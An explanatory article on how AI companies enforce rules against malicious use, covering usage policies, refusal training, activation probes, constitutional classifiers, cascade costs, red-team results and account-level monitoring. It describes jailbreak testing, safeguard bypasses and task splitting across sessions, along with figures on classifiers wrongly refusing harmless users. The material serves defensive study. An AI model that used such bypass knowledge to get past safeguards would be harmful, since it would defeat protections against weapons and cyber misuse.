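# How AI companies enforce rules against malicious use

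## Usage policies that forbid malicious purposes

Companies that offer large AI models to the public forbid people to use them for malicious purposes, such as hacking, covert propaganda, political repression, fraud and making weapons. They write these prohibitions into a usage policy, also known as an acceptable use policy, which sets the rules for what people may do with their models. The rules are harder to enforce than to write, because a company can see a customer's requests, the model's answers and some account details, but has to infer the customer's purpose from evidence. Companies' enforcement methods include automatic screening, reviews of account history, investigations, bans, sharing intelligence with other companies and checking users' identities.

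Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the makers of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, each publish a policy that forbids malicious uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026 and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November, while Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024. Google's policy is a few hundred words long, while Anthropic's is 17 pages, according to the trade press article *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's rules apply to everyone who submits inputs to its models, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider, a reseller or another firm's app. Under these rules, users are also responsible for their agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through browsers and other tools.

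### What the three companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bases its rules on cyber attacks mainly on the consent of the target's owner. Users may not look for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an outsider into a system, "without authorization of the system owner", and similar conditions apply to interception tools and to bypassing security controls. Anthropic exempts lawful research on a user's own systems, work the owner has authorised, and work within a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI addresses cyber attacks in one line, which forbids "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Google bars content that facilitates phishing, malware or the disruption of services and does not mention consent. Read literally, its rule forbids a fake phishing email that a firm writes to train its own staff, unless one of Google's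 general exceptions applies.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines influence operations as attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". The company's usage policy has no clause that names them, but it bans deceit and impersonation. It also bans political campaigning and lobbying, whether or not they deceive anyone. Anthropic's policy now has a section on deceptive political and commercial campaigns, which covers fake personas and news outlets, hidden sponsors, and networks of sites that plant claims for search engines and AI systems to pick up. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had already prohibited this conduct, but in several separate sections. It combined the rules after it found state media outlets, propaganda offices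 and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Google's policy refers explicitly to intent in its section on misinformation, where four of the five items end with "in order to deceive".

Consent also matters in the rules on surveillance. Anthropic forbids tracking people's movements, communications or associations without their consent, whether live or from stored data, and forbids work on tools for doing so. It also forbids predictive policing and searching for material that a government wants to censor. It permits journalism, content moderation and fraud checks that an account holder has agreed to, unless they serve a forbidden purpose. OpenAI bans monitoring or profiling people through their private information without authorisation, and bans some practices outright, such as real-time biometric identification in public spaces. Google has a single line forbidding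 content that tracks or monitors people without their consent.

No owner's or subject's consent could make weapons work acceptable. Anthropic forbids designing, producing or testing weapons, writing their targeting software, arming drones, and trying to make a biological or chemical agent more lethal or harder to detect. OpenAI prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use", including for conventional weapons. Google has no clause that names weapons, and its closest rules cover violence, terrorism and instructions for making illegal substances.

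All of these bans allow some exceptions. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions in contracts with some government customers, OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners, and Google allows uses whose public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

### Rules about content, actors and purposes

How hard a prohibition is to enforce depends largely on what kind of fact shows a violation. A content rule concerns what the model produces. For example, all three companies ban sexual material involving children, and a reviewer can identify a violation by looking at the output, regardless of who asked for it or why.

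An actor rule concerns who the user is and where they are. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars any organisation more than half owned by firms from regions Anthropic does not serve, such as China, even if the organisation itself operates elsewhere. OpenAI requires police, intelligence and national security users to get its approval first. Payment details, company registers and network addresses can help companies check users' identity and location, although false papers can defeat these checks.

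An intent-based rule forbids a purpose, such as stealing data, rather than a particular kind of text. Suppose a user asks for a network scanning script that sends a short message to every address in a given range, notes which machines reply, and lists the programs and versions running on them. A company could enforce a content rule against scanning scripts by reading the answer, and an actor rule by checking whether the account belongs to someone it is willing to serve. It wouldn't need to know the user's motive for either. Under an intent-based rule, the request is proper when an administrator wants to know which machines need updates and a violation when an intruder wants to know which ones to break into, even if the two scripts are identical.

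Anthropic's consent test eases this problem a little, because a contract can document consent, whereas intent is a state of mind. A curious student who probes a stranger's network for weak points may mean no harm but still lack permission. But neither consent nor intent is visible in the script, and a user can easily lie about owning the network.

Published enforcement totals tend to mix these kinds of rules. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. It lists breaches of its usage policy, terms of service and regional policy together as grounds for action, so the total doesn't show how many of those users had malicious aims.

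### Why companies write rules about purpose

Companies accept the difficulty because much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning it serves both harmless and harmful ends. Security staff scan networks, write attack code to prove that a flaw is real, and take malware apart to see how it works. A vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker may want the same facts about how a pathogen spreads. Journalists who expose a propaganda network have to collect and translate its posts. A ban on the content would stop these people along with the attackers, and might well hinder the legitimate users more because they are more likely to obey it.

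Anthropic tried the broader sort of rule and later narrowed it. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) still prohibited any use of Claude for political campaigning or lobbying. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users complained the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, and the company narrowed it to deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. The 2026 text also drops the flat rule against personalised targeting, as Rijo notes. Anthropic gives no figures for how much legitimate work the old ban blocked, so the complaints are evidence that it hindered such work, but not of how much. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced a similar change in December 2024, adding exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic work.

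In practice, something close to a content rule still applies to the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's products block certain outputs in real time, and the company says a block "does not by itself indicate a violation" of the policy, acknowledging that blocks also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Some of these people can apply for looser safeguards through a verification programme.

### From terms of service to threat reports

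Online services have long reserved the right in their terms of service to close accounts for unlawful or abusive conduct. Rules specific to AI models grew out of that practice. OpenAI has kept a changelog of its rules since February 2021, when an early entry clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. At that stage, OpenAI exercised much of its control before use, by requiring developers to describe their application and wait for approval. In October 2022 it stopped making them wait, and on 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications at all, saying that it would instead monitor for violations by "a combination of automated and manual methods". It released ChatGPT three weeks later. The change mattered for intent-based rules in particular, because applying for approval had required developers to declare a purpose, which members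 of the public don't have to do when they type a question.

The policies became more specific over the next few years. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2023) banned "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities" and gave examples. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) sorted its rules by "who can use our products and for what purposes".

In February 2024, OpenAI became the first AI laboratory to publish reports on the misuse it had stopped, according to Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. By October, it had disrupted more than 20 operations that year (OpenAI, 2024, *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI*). By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since it began publishing the reports (Nimmo, 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). These counts include only what the company found and chose to publish, so they don't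 show how much it missed. Anthropic published its first threat intelligence report in April 2025.

Both companies now employ investigators who study serious misuse, try to work out who is behind it and cut off access. In a case from August 2026, OpenAI followed some AI-generated social media posts to a self-described expert community in Israel, which had misattributed academic papers and an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favorably. The accounts behind it originated in Russia, which no single post would have been enough to establish.

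### The steps of enforcement

The order of work on Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page is a fair guide to how a company goes from a rule to a ban:

1. Detect suspicious activity, through automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners or public sources.
2. Investigate what the user was doing and by what methods.
3. Attribute the activity to a person or group, where the evidence allows.
4. Disrupt it by banning the accounts involved.
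5. Strengthen the classifiers (models that score requests or answers for signs of prohibited use), the policies and the product's other safeguards.
6. Share the findings with governments, partner organisations and the public, where relevant.

Companies also differ in how sure they must be of a violation before they act. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to act "if we learn" of a violation. Since November 2026, the policy has allowed action if "we suspect" one, a change that Rijo found by comparing the two texts. The company also added warnings and limits on use to its list of penalties. A lower threshold suits intent-based rules, since a company will seldom learn for certain what a customer meant to do, but it also makes innocent customers more likely to lose access. Google describes a more gradual process on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. It notifies users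 once it has confirmed a violation, may restrict them if they repeat it, and lets them appeal a restriction. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary, and it also hears appeals.

All of this assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download and run them. The licence may contain much the same prohibitions as a usage policy, as Meta's licences for its Llama models do. But the developer never receives users' requests, so it cannot screen them or ban accounts. Users can delete any classifier that came with the download, and the developer cannot recall copies. It can still rely on contract and copyright law, which may restrain an identifiable company with assets but will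 do little to stop an anonymous criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Firms that host open-weight models for paying customers can enforce their own rules on the requests they handle.

### How to measure a detector

Three numbers describe how well the first step works. The detection rate is the share of malicious cases that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all cases that really are malicious, and it depends on the users, not on the detector. Writing d, f and b for the three, the share of flags that are correct is

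d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)).

Violations can be very rare. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.002% of which contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is about five conversations, so chance alone could have halved or doubled the figure, which also excludes any violations the analysis missed. As an illustration, a million conversations at that rate would contain 20 violations. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 18 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct. A perfect detection rate would add only two correct flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false alarms, but about 85% of the remaining flags would still be wrong.

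## Screening requests as they arrive

Suppose a user asks for the network-scanning script from the earlier example. The company has a few seconds before the answer reaches the user, too little time for a person to review the request, so software has to screen it. The model may refuse, because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. Meanwhile, detectors score the request, and then the answer as the model writes it. If a score passes a threshold, the system can block the answer, send the request to a weaker model, warn the user or log the exchange for review.

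### The layers of screening

Developers build refusal into a model by training it on requests it should decline, including disguised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, describes this training. OpenAI trained the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two layers would be less likely to fail on the same requests. It also tested the refusals with the other safeguards off, using prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, so about one in twelve still worked, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison favours Astra because the prompts were written to defeat earlier models.

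Refusal training can become less effective from one version of a model to the next. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, describes such a lapse in an early version of OpenAI's next flagship model. With the biological classifiers off, the model rarely refused a set of requests about evading biosecurity screening. Every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all without the classifiers.

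The cheapest detector is a probe, which reads the model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the computation required for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open-weight models. A probe on all of its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about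 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is harder than training it to judge a complete one. The training labels describe whole exchanges, but the harm may begin halfway through. If two exchanges open with the same innocent words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not set off an alarm. They also weighted each position in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the averaged score at that position and τ is a constant, set to 1. Positions with high scores then dominate the training error, so the probe is penalized little for rating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless. It is penalized heavily for a confident alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange, which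 suits a system where one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

The detectors that need more computing power are separate language models that read the text. An input classifier reads the request, and an output classifier reads the answer as it is generated. An exchange classifier reads the request and answer together, because some answers look harmless on their own. For example, a scanning script is ordinary code, but it looks suspicious if the user named a bank and asked how to stay unnoticed.

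### From a written rule to a classifier

A usage policy is too general to train a classifier on. For example, requests seldom show whether the user has "authorization of the system owner", so nobody could label thousands of them by that rule. The company therefore writes a longer specification in ordinary language, listing the kinds of content that should and should not trigger the classifier. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, and its researchers describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025).

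The next step is to produce examples of both prohibited and permitted requests. Sharma and colleagues generated synthetic training data from the constitution, varied it through data augmentation, and added large pools of harmless requests and answers. For a rule on malware, the prohibited examples might include requests to write ransomware, and the permitted ones might include questions about how a famous ransomware attack spread. Harmless examples that resemble prohibited ones are especially useful, because without them a classifier may learn to flag any request containing the word "ransomware". With synthetic data, the company also doesn't have to wait for real violations, which are rare, and can produce a new training set whenever the rule changes.

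Engineers then train an existing language model on these examples to score harm. Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, for the main classifier in its 2026 system. Finally, they choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones, so the choice is partly a policy decision about how many legitimate customers the company is willing to refuse to catch an attacker.

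Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to stop some requests it believes are harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

A company can also reduce wrongful blocks by improving the classifier instead of moving the threshold. At release, Fable 5's classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months later the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic checked that it would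 still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no detection rate, so readers can't tell whether the change let more harmful requests through.

### Accuracy and cost since 2025

The 2025 system had separate input and output classifiers. It refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, which Cunningham and colleagues say limited its practical use. Their 2026 replacement is a cascade that starts with a probe, which uses little computing and checks every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a more compute-intensive exchange classifier reads the text. The system then combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

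Because a flag from the probe leads only to another check, engineers can set the probe to flag generously. Anthropic tested the cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting 1 December 2025, recording only what the system would have done. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so the classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe had flagged.

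Cunningham and colleagues also paid outside testers to attack four designs. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
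|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. The new design would add less than 1% to the cost of running a model if the older one still added 23%. The gain in accuracy is less certain. The researchers compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one.

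The counts of vulnerabilities are also very small. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If vulnerabilities turned up at random at that rate, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time, so the final design's better score could be luck. But other evidence also favours the final design, as the table does. The testers spent about 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to all the questions. Expert testers outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two exchange classifiers, with substantial effort and automated tools.

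Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older system. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The drop varies by attack, however, and a determined attacker can look for one that reduces performance less.

These figures don't measure how well Anthropic screens cyber requests. Many programmers ask questions that resemble an attacker's, whereas few ordinary users need detailed help with nerve agents.

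### OpenAI's two-tier system

OpenAI also runs a fast check before a more compute-intensive one. Its first classifier finds conversations about biology or cybersecurity, whether or not they look harmful. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then determines where the answer falls in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, screens for harm from the start. Identifying a topic is easier than identifying harm, and a topic filter is perhaps less likely to miss a disguised attack, but it sends every security professional's ordinary questions to the compute-intensive second check.

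Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has also used detectors that read the model's activations in higher-risk uses. If the detectors find signs that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check runs. The answer then resumes or stops permanently. OpenAI has to train new detectors for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

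OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. The increase could come from blocking more broadly or from identifying harmful activity more accurately, so the figure doesn't measure the safeguards' accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges that they get in the way of some harmless users.

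SecureBio tested OpenAI's biological safeguards on a mix of requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. With safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests and 4.7% of the harmless ones, so it missed about half as many harmful requests but refused more harmless ones. The refusal rates for harmless requests would not hold for ordinary traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology.

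### How Anthropic sorts cyber requests

The rule against cyber attacks depends on the user's intent, but a classifier has to apply it without that information. In 2026, Anthropic addressed this by sorting cyber requests according to how much they help attackers compared with defenders. It published four categories for Fable 5. In these categories, an exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system, and penetration testing is an attempted break-in to test a system's defences.

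| Category | Examples | Default treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading security software, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
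| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart | Allow, apart from errors |

The scanning script counts as low-risk dual use, so the user might receive it or might be blocked by the safety margin. If the user then asked for an exploit against a machine on the list, Fable 5's classifiers should block the request even if the user owned the machine.

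Anthropic concedes that the prohibited category has legitimate uses. Defenders regularly evade security software and copy data out of networks to test whether an attacker could. The company prohibits help with these tasks because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm. For high-risk dual use, it says that whether a request is proper or harmful depends on who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A classifier can't reliably determine either from the text, so Anthropic blocks the whole category until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

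According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, less capable models also block both prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests by default. Verified defenders can apply to have the block on high-risk dual use lifted, but the block on prohibited use stays. OpenAI makes a similar distinction, and its tests suggest how much defensive work such a default can stop. On tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for verified defenders.

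These categories also affect what counts as an error. Anthropic defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. If a penetration tester with a signed contract asks for an exploit, the request is within scope, so blocking it counts as correct even though the tester has done nothing wrong. False positive rates defined this way therefore understate how many innocent people the classifiers block.

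Whether a request counts as high-risk or low-risk depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that other widely available models can find, since defenders need to fix them, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. As rival models improve, the same requests will move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one. The cyber classifiers also leave out a good deal of malicious use, including fraud and scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic covers some of the omitted subjects with other classifiers.

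Outside pressure can move a threshold quickly, as it did with Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on 1 July. The new classifier wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging than before.

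Anthropic's own tests found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws. If those results are right, the fix burdens ordinary programmers to close a gap that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in calling the bypass minor, but it reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards before and after the change judged them extraordinarily strong.

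Some evidence also comes from real misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cyber operations used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None used Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards and is available only to organisations Anthropic selects. One would expect this if Fable 5's stricter screening worked, but Fable 5 was on sale for only a little over two of those nine months, and the report can include only the cases that Anthropic found. The report also shows that attackers got substantial help from the other models, including for a Russian espionage campaign that used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it.

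### Base rates and the choice of response

Because misuse is rare, most of a detector's flags are false alarms, which limits what a company can safely automate. If 100 out of 10 million requests are malicious, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate catches 90 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one harmless request in 111,000. Anthropic's 2026 cascade flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal, more than 50 times that rate, though the 0.05% includes some requests that really did break the rules.

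Whether a company should act on such a weak signal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, the detector stops about 111 harmless requests for every malicious one. Blocking them all is worthwhile if stopping a malicious request prevents, on average, more than 111 times the harm done by refusing a harmless one. Requests for help with ransomware or a biological weapon could easily meet that threshold, but for minor breaches of the rules the same detector would do more harm than good. The burden on users as a whole is modest, at one request in a thousand, but it falls heavily on a few groups, such as security researchers, who may be blocked several times a day.

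Banning every flagged account would be much harder to justify. An innocent customer might lose years of saved work, or a business might lose a service its products depend on. If each flag came from a different account, more than 99% of the bans would be wrong.

If a flagged request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused, a user flagged by mistake can still get help. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an Opus model, which can help with most ordinary work but is less useful to an attacker. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. According to the trade site Tech Jack Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed Fable 5 falling back in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request could be much lower.

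Innocent users still get worse results when safeguards divert their requests to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives results from Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on those that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The tasks in the two sets differed, but the diverted ones don't seem to have been unusually hard, since Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% of the test when it worked alone. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, far more than one would expect from the rates for general traffic.

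Companies also have to decide whether to tell users when a safeguard is applied. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricted work on developing advanced language models. After complaints from open-source researchers and safety experts, it made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Secrecy can make attacks harder, because a visible block shows attackers which attempts failed. OpenAI told its hired testers which layer of safeguards had stopped them, and found that this helped them search for weak points more systematically. But a user who doesn't know about a safeguard can't appeal against it, and may rely on a worse answer without realising.

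A company can also let the answer through and log the exchange for a slower check. Anthropic has backed its real-time classifiers with more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. Logging suits requests that are suspicious but not dangerous enough to block, although it can't prevent harm from the exchange it records. Companies also can't use it for customers with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers.

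People cannot review every flag. At five minutes each, the 10,090 flags in the example would take about 840 hours. Anthropic's second stage cleared about 99% of flagged traffic. If a second detector in the example cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct flags, 81 malicious requests and about 100 harmless ones would remain. Then 45% of the remaining flags would be correct, and a reviewer could read them all in two working days.

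The calculation assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes. If the second misclassified the same requests as the first, it would clear far fewer false alarms. This is one reason to pair a probe with a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier on attempted attacks were less closely correlated than those of two text classifiers. They also found that the probe and classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

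Even then, more than half of the flags would be wrong, and the reviewer would often need to know what else the user had been doing. When an account's flags reach a set level at OpenAI, the account may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, who can look at the pattern of use as well as the request.

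## Reviewing an account's behaviour over time

The simplest way to use an account's history is to count its flags. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, and an innocent programmer sends a thousand requests in a month. The programmer would get one false alarm on average, and if false alarms occur at random, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. An intruder who hides 20 malicious requests among 980 ordinary ones would trigger about 19 flags if the classifier catches 90% of malicious requests. Any one flag is weak evidence, but a threshold of ten flags a month would separate these two accounts almost perfectly.

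In practice, however, false alarms cluster on security professionals, so a penetration tester might set off ten in a few days. Some misuse sets off no alarm, because each request is harmless by itself. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer would have to see many such requests to tell which. Reviewers therefore need to know what an account has been doing as well as how often it has set off an alarm.

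*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much a detector gains by looking across sessions. Its test set of 336 cases included attacks divided among separate sessions, which is called task splitting. A detector that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks, and one that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72%. The paper's own detector, also called Magnet, caught 75%. It records which components of a known attack the model has supplied in each session, such as a fake login page or code for sending emails, and combines them into one list per user. It flags the user when the share of an attack's components they have collected passes a threshold.

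Looking across sessions produced a large gain, but with 336 cases, the three-point difference between the two cross-session designs is weak evidence that one is better. About 95% of the flags from both designs were correct, but attacks were far more common in the test set than in real traffic, where most flags would probably be wrong. The test also covered only two kinds of attack, phishing and firebombs, and relied on components that experts had listed beforehand, so an attack that nobody has listed would go unnoticed.

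### Grouping conversations with Clio

Account-level review reduces millions of conversations to a list short enough for people to read. A model summarises each conversation, and the system groups the summaries by similarity or by account. A model then scores each group for signs of harm, and reviewers start with the highest scores.

Anthropic's early system was Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the language and the task that the user wanted done. A second model turns the description of the task into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Clio then sorts the embeddings into groups by k-means clustering. This algorithm starts with k centres, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members,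 and repeats until the groups settle. Each round reduces the total

Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

where x is a conversation's embedding and c(x) is the centre of its group. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary. Clio arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Two requests for a network scanning script should end up close together even if they have no words in common.

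Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But this only tested sorting by topic, and a system could do that well and still miss misuse.

Better evidence comes from the accounts that Anthropic found with Clio. In one group, many accounts had asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. In another group, many accounts had started sexual role-play with the same complicated prompt. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for a single breach of its rule on sexual content, but it acted here because the accounts were coordinated. Clio also led investigators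 to several accounts that were reselling access to Claude. Some of these users had varied the format of their requests enough to defeat a simple text search.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. Claude gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each group's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures agreed fairly well (r = 0.71). The disagreements showed that the classifiers had raised false alarms about job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The comparison can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share, because it treats Claude's scores as correct.

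Clio is of little use for detecting rare events. A group needs many similar conversations, so a single request for help with a terrible weapon will not form one. Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user intends, especially if the user has spread the work over several companies' models. Anthropic therefore treats a suspicious group as a lead and does not automatically ban the accounts in it.

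### Summarising a single account

Clio analyses activity across many users, whereas the system that Sumers and colleagues describe examines one user in depth. Anthropic built the latter for Claude's ability to operate a computer, released in October 2024. A model summarises each exchange, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering the user's apparent intent and any real-world effects. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, so a model can read them together and report on the user's overall activity. The report describes possible harms and cites the exchanges that best illustrate them.

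The model also assigns each user to a harm tier, using definitions and examples written by Anthropic's staff, and the tier determines which users a person should review. The reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to describe a violation, reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because, if the report is wrong about a user, the exchanges it cites will probably support the error.

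Anthropic's staff compared the short summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether there was harm. At 96% accuracy, about eight of the summaries behind a report on 200 exchanges would be inaccurate. That is tolerable when the pattern appears in most of the exchanges, but risky when it depends on two or three. The longer reports were harder to check for accuracy, and Sumers and colleagues say only that these reports proved highly reliable.

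Unlike an ordinary classifier, the model can flag harms that nobody has described to it. For instance, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions did not explicitly cover. Apart from the work of known testers, though, the worst behaviour the system found in its first months was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so those months provided little evidence of how it would perform against a serious attacker.

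Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company now also uses the method to look for harmful cyber activity and automated influence operations. Anthropic's investigators have used it together with Clio and the classifiers to find accounts that the company then banned. Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research institutions run their own studies with it.

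### Signals that link accounts

A banned user can open another account, and a large operation may run dozens at once, so reviewers also look for signs that several accounts have the same operator. Isak and Dressman list shared payment instruments, device fingerprints (the combination of settings that distinguishes one computer from another), authentication tokens and network addresses. These are harder to change from one account to the next than a user name.

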